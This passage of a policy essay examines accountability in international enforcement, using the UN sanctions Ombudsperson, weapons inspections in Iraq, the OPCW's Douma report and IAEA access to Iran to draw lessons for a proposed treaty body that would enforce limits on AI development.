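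By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through this process, granting 72 (69 per cent) and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The success rate has fallen, possibly because people with strong cases petitioned first. By August 2018 the committee had granted 57 petitions and refused 17 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018), but only 15 of the next 31 succeeded. Kadi, one of the early successes, left the list in October 2012 after nearly 11 years.

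The procedure would be far too slow for AI enforcement. Chekkouri's case took 14 months, while the training run in the invented case took 17 days.

### How independent is the Ombudsperson?

Even a successful petitioner does not learn whether the original listing was a mistake. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson says it considers only the information available now and does not review the committee's first decision. Petitioners can't appeal, and those who lose need relevant new information to try again, according to the Office's *For Future Petitioners*. The full reports stay confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether refusals were justified.

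The Ombudsperson also depends on governments for evidence. In two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven states never replied to requests for information. The 2024 report said that the UN Secretariat's reforms "do not truly resolve the underlying structural problems" behind the office's lack of autonomy.

Funding has been another weakness. The Ombudsperson works under a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval, and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported in 2025 that the position had become less secure. In one case the UN had no money for travel, so the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, cancelled interviews with a petitioner and a character witness. The interview went ahead later, after the committee allowed two extra months.

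The post was vacant for most of a year from August 2017. In June 2024 the Secretary-General reappointed Malanjum until February 2027, the longest service UN rules allow, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective that October. The 2025 report does not connect the resignation to the problems with money or contracts.

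Powerful people can avoid the procedure altogether through a political decision. In November 2025 the Security Council passed a resolution removing Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, from the list, as noted in Security Council Report's *Briefing from the Chairs of the Counter-Terrorism-Related Committees* (2025). The Council had obvious diplomatic reasons to do so, but an ordinary petitioner has to wait for an investigation.

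### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons and reported regularly to the Council. Many of the inspectors were on loan from governments, and the commission relied on those governments for intelligence.

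Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, partly without telling the commission's leaders. Journalists and their sources exposed this abuse, rather than a UN audit. The commission's public reports had described what inspectors found but not what the Americans were collecting.

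The exposure did affect the next inspectorate. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. They entered Iraq in November 2002, alongside nuclear inspectors from the IAEA.

The United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency established they were forgeries. One letter bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. He also said three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

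When the American-led invasion began 13 days later, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons and wanted months more to pursue them. But the nuclear finding was public, independent and correct, and it did not stop the war. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, then a rebel-held town in Syria. The United States, Britain and France blamed a government chemical attack and bombed Syrian targets on 14 April. Chemical weapons inspectors from the OPCW reached the site a week later, so their work could not have influenced the decision to bomb.

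Their final report, published in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that two inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had handled the evidence. One, an engineer, thought the two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. The other complained that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence.

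The OPCW replied in February 2020 that the engineer had played only a minor supporting role and had never belonged to the fact-finding team. The other inspector had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The OPCW said both men had incomplete information, and its Director-General stood by the report. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. The team had also looked into claims that the attack had been staged and found no concrete information to support them.

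The later investigation makes the OPCW's case much stronger. But its 2020 inquiry examined the leak and did not ask outsiders to decide which analysis was better. The public could read the official report and some leaked papers but not the full evidence. Russia kept using the disagreement to attack the organisation, and José Bustani, whom member states had dismissed as Director-General in 2002, supported the dissenters. A trusted panel with access to both analyses might not have persuaded Russia, but it would have given everyone else a better basis for judging the dispute. An enforcement body should therefore keep every inspector's dissent in the case file, put a commitment to it in the log and let the audit board rule on it before the final report appears.

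### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The Board had not authorised force, and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. But the timing helped Iran argue that the agency had prepared the way for the attack.

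Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attack. The IAEA estimates that just before it, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not said what happened to this material. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the enriched uranium for a year and a half.

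The agency has kept asking Iran for access. In June 2026 its Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but stopped short of referring Iran to the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By November the agency was asking for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

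Iran argues that a country under attack cannot be expected to allow normal inspections. A new war began in February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. In September Iran called routine inspections "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. In November its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western governments counter that no technical obstacle to access remains. Both sides have a point, since the attacks interrupted the monitoring and Iran's refusal has prolonged the interruption.

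A strike on a data centre could have the same effect. The centre's meters and cameras would stop working, and any chips that survived would be much easier to move than nuclear material. Under MIRI's draft, a Protective Action ends when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when someone verifies that the hardware is gone, or when the attacking state decides that the threat has passed. If the target shuts inspectors out, the first two conditions become very difficult to meet, leaving the attacking state to decide when to stop.

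### What a treaty could do about refusal

A treaty can penalise a state for refusing inspection and reduce its excuses for doing so, but it cannot force the state to admit inspectors. The log should record each refusal with its date and the state's reasons. After a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, other members could stop selling the state AI chips. This might work better than similar pressure on a nuclear programme, because few countries can make advanced chips and the agency would already track every sale under MIRI's draft. Stopping sales would do little about chips the state already owns.

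Inspected states also need some protection from misuse of the information they provide. UNSCOM showed that the fear of spying can be justified. The enforcement body should employ its own inspectors, and the audit board should check who has opened the files on sensitive sites. Neither rule would reassure a state that expected to be bombed whatever it did.

The problem is worse when the refusing state sits on the Executive Council and can vote on complaints about itself. Barring members from voting in their own cases would help, though a great power could still ignore the Council's decision.

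### Decoration or deterrent

Sceptics argue that review has little effect without the power to enforce its findings. Their strongest evidence is Iraq in 2003, when the IAEA publicly exposed a forgery before the invasion and the invasion went ahead anyway. The governments that bombed Syria after Douma did not wait for inspectors, and Iran's bombed sites remain closed to inspectors after 17 months of demands. Voters did not always punish leaders who ignored the findings. George W. Bush and Tony Blair both won their next elections after invading Iraq. A sceptic could add that an impressive audit board might even help an abusive body by making it look accountable.

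Others hold that a trusted record discourages abuse and shapes later decisions. In March 2003 the United States and Britain stopped seeking a Security Council resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq because they could not get enough votes. The inspectors' reports had given reluctant governments a good reason to refuse. That July the White House admitted that the claim about African uranium should not have been in the President's State of the Union address. Ten years later, the British Parliament voted against bombing Syria after a debate in which members repeatedly referred to the mistaken intelligence on Iraq. These effects were real, but it is hard to tell how much came from the inspectors' record and how much from the war itself.

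The sanctions list supports parts of both views. For years, complaints about unfair listings brought only modest reforms. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson after European judges had shown that they could stop the EU from enforcing the list, and the office became much more effective once its recommendations took effect by default. More than 70 petitioners have won removal through the office. This is good evidence for giving an AI audit board the power to suspend routine orders, where the enforcement body needs companies, banks and courts to cooperate. There is much weaker evidence that any finding would stop a great power that had already decided to use force.
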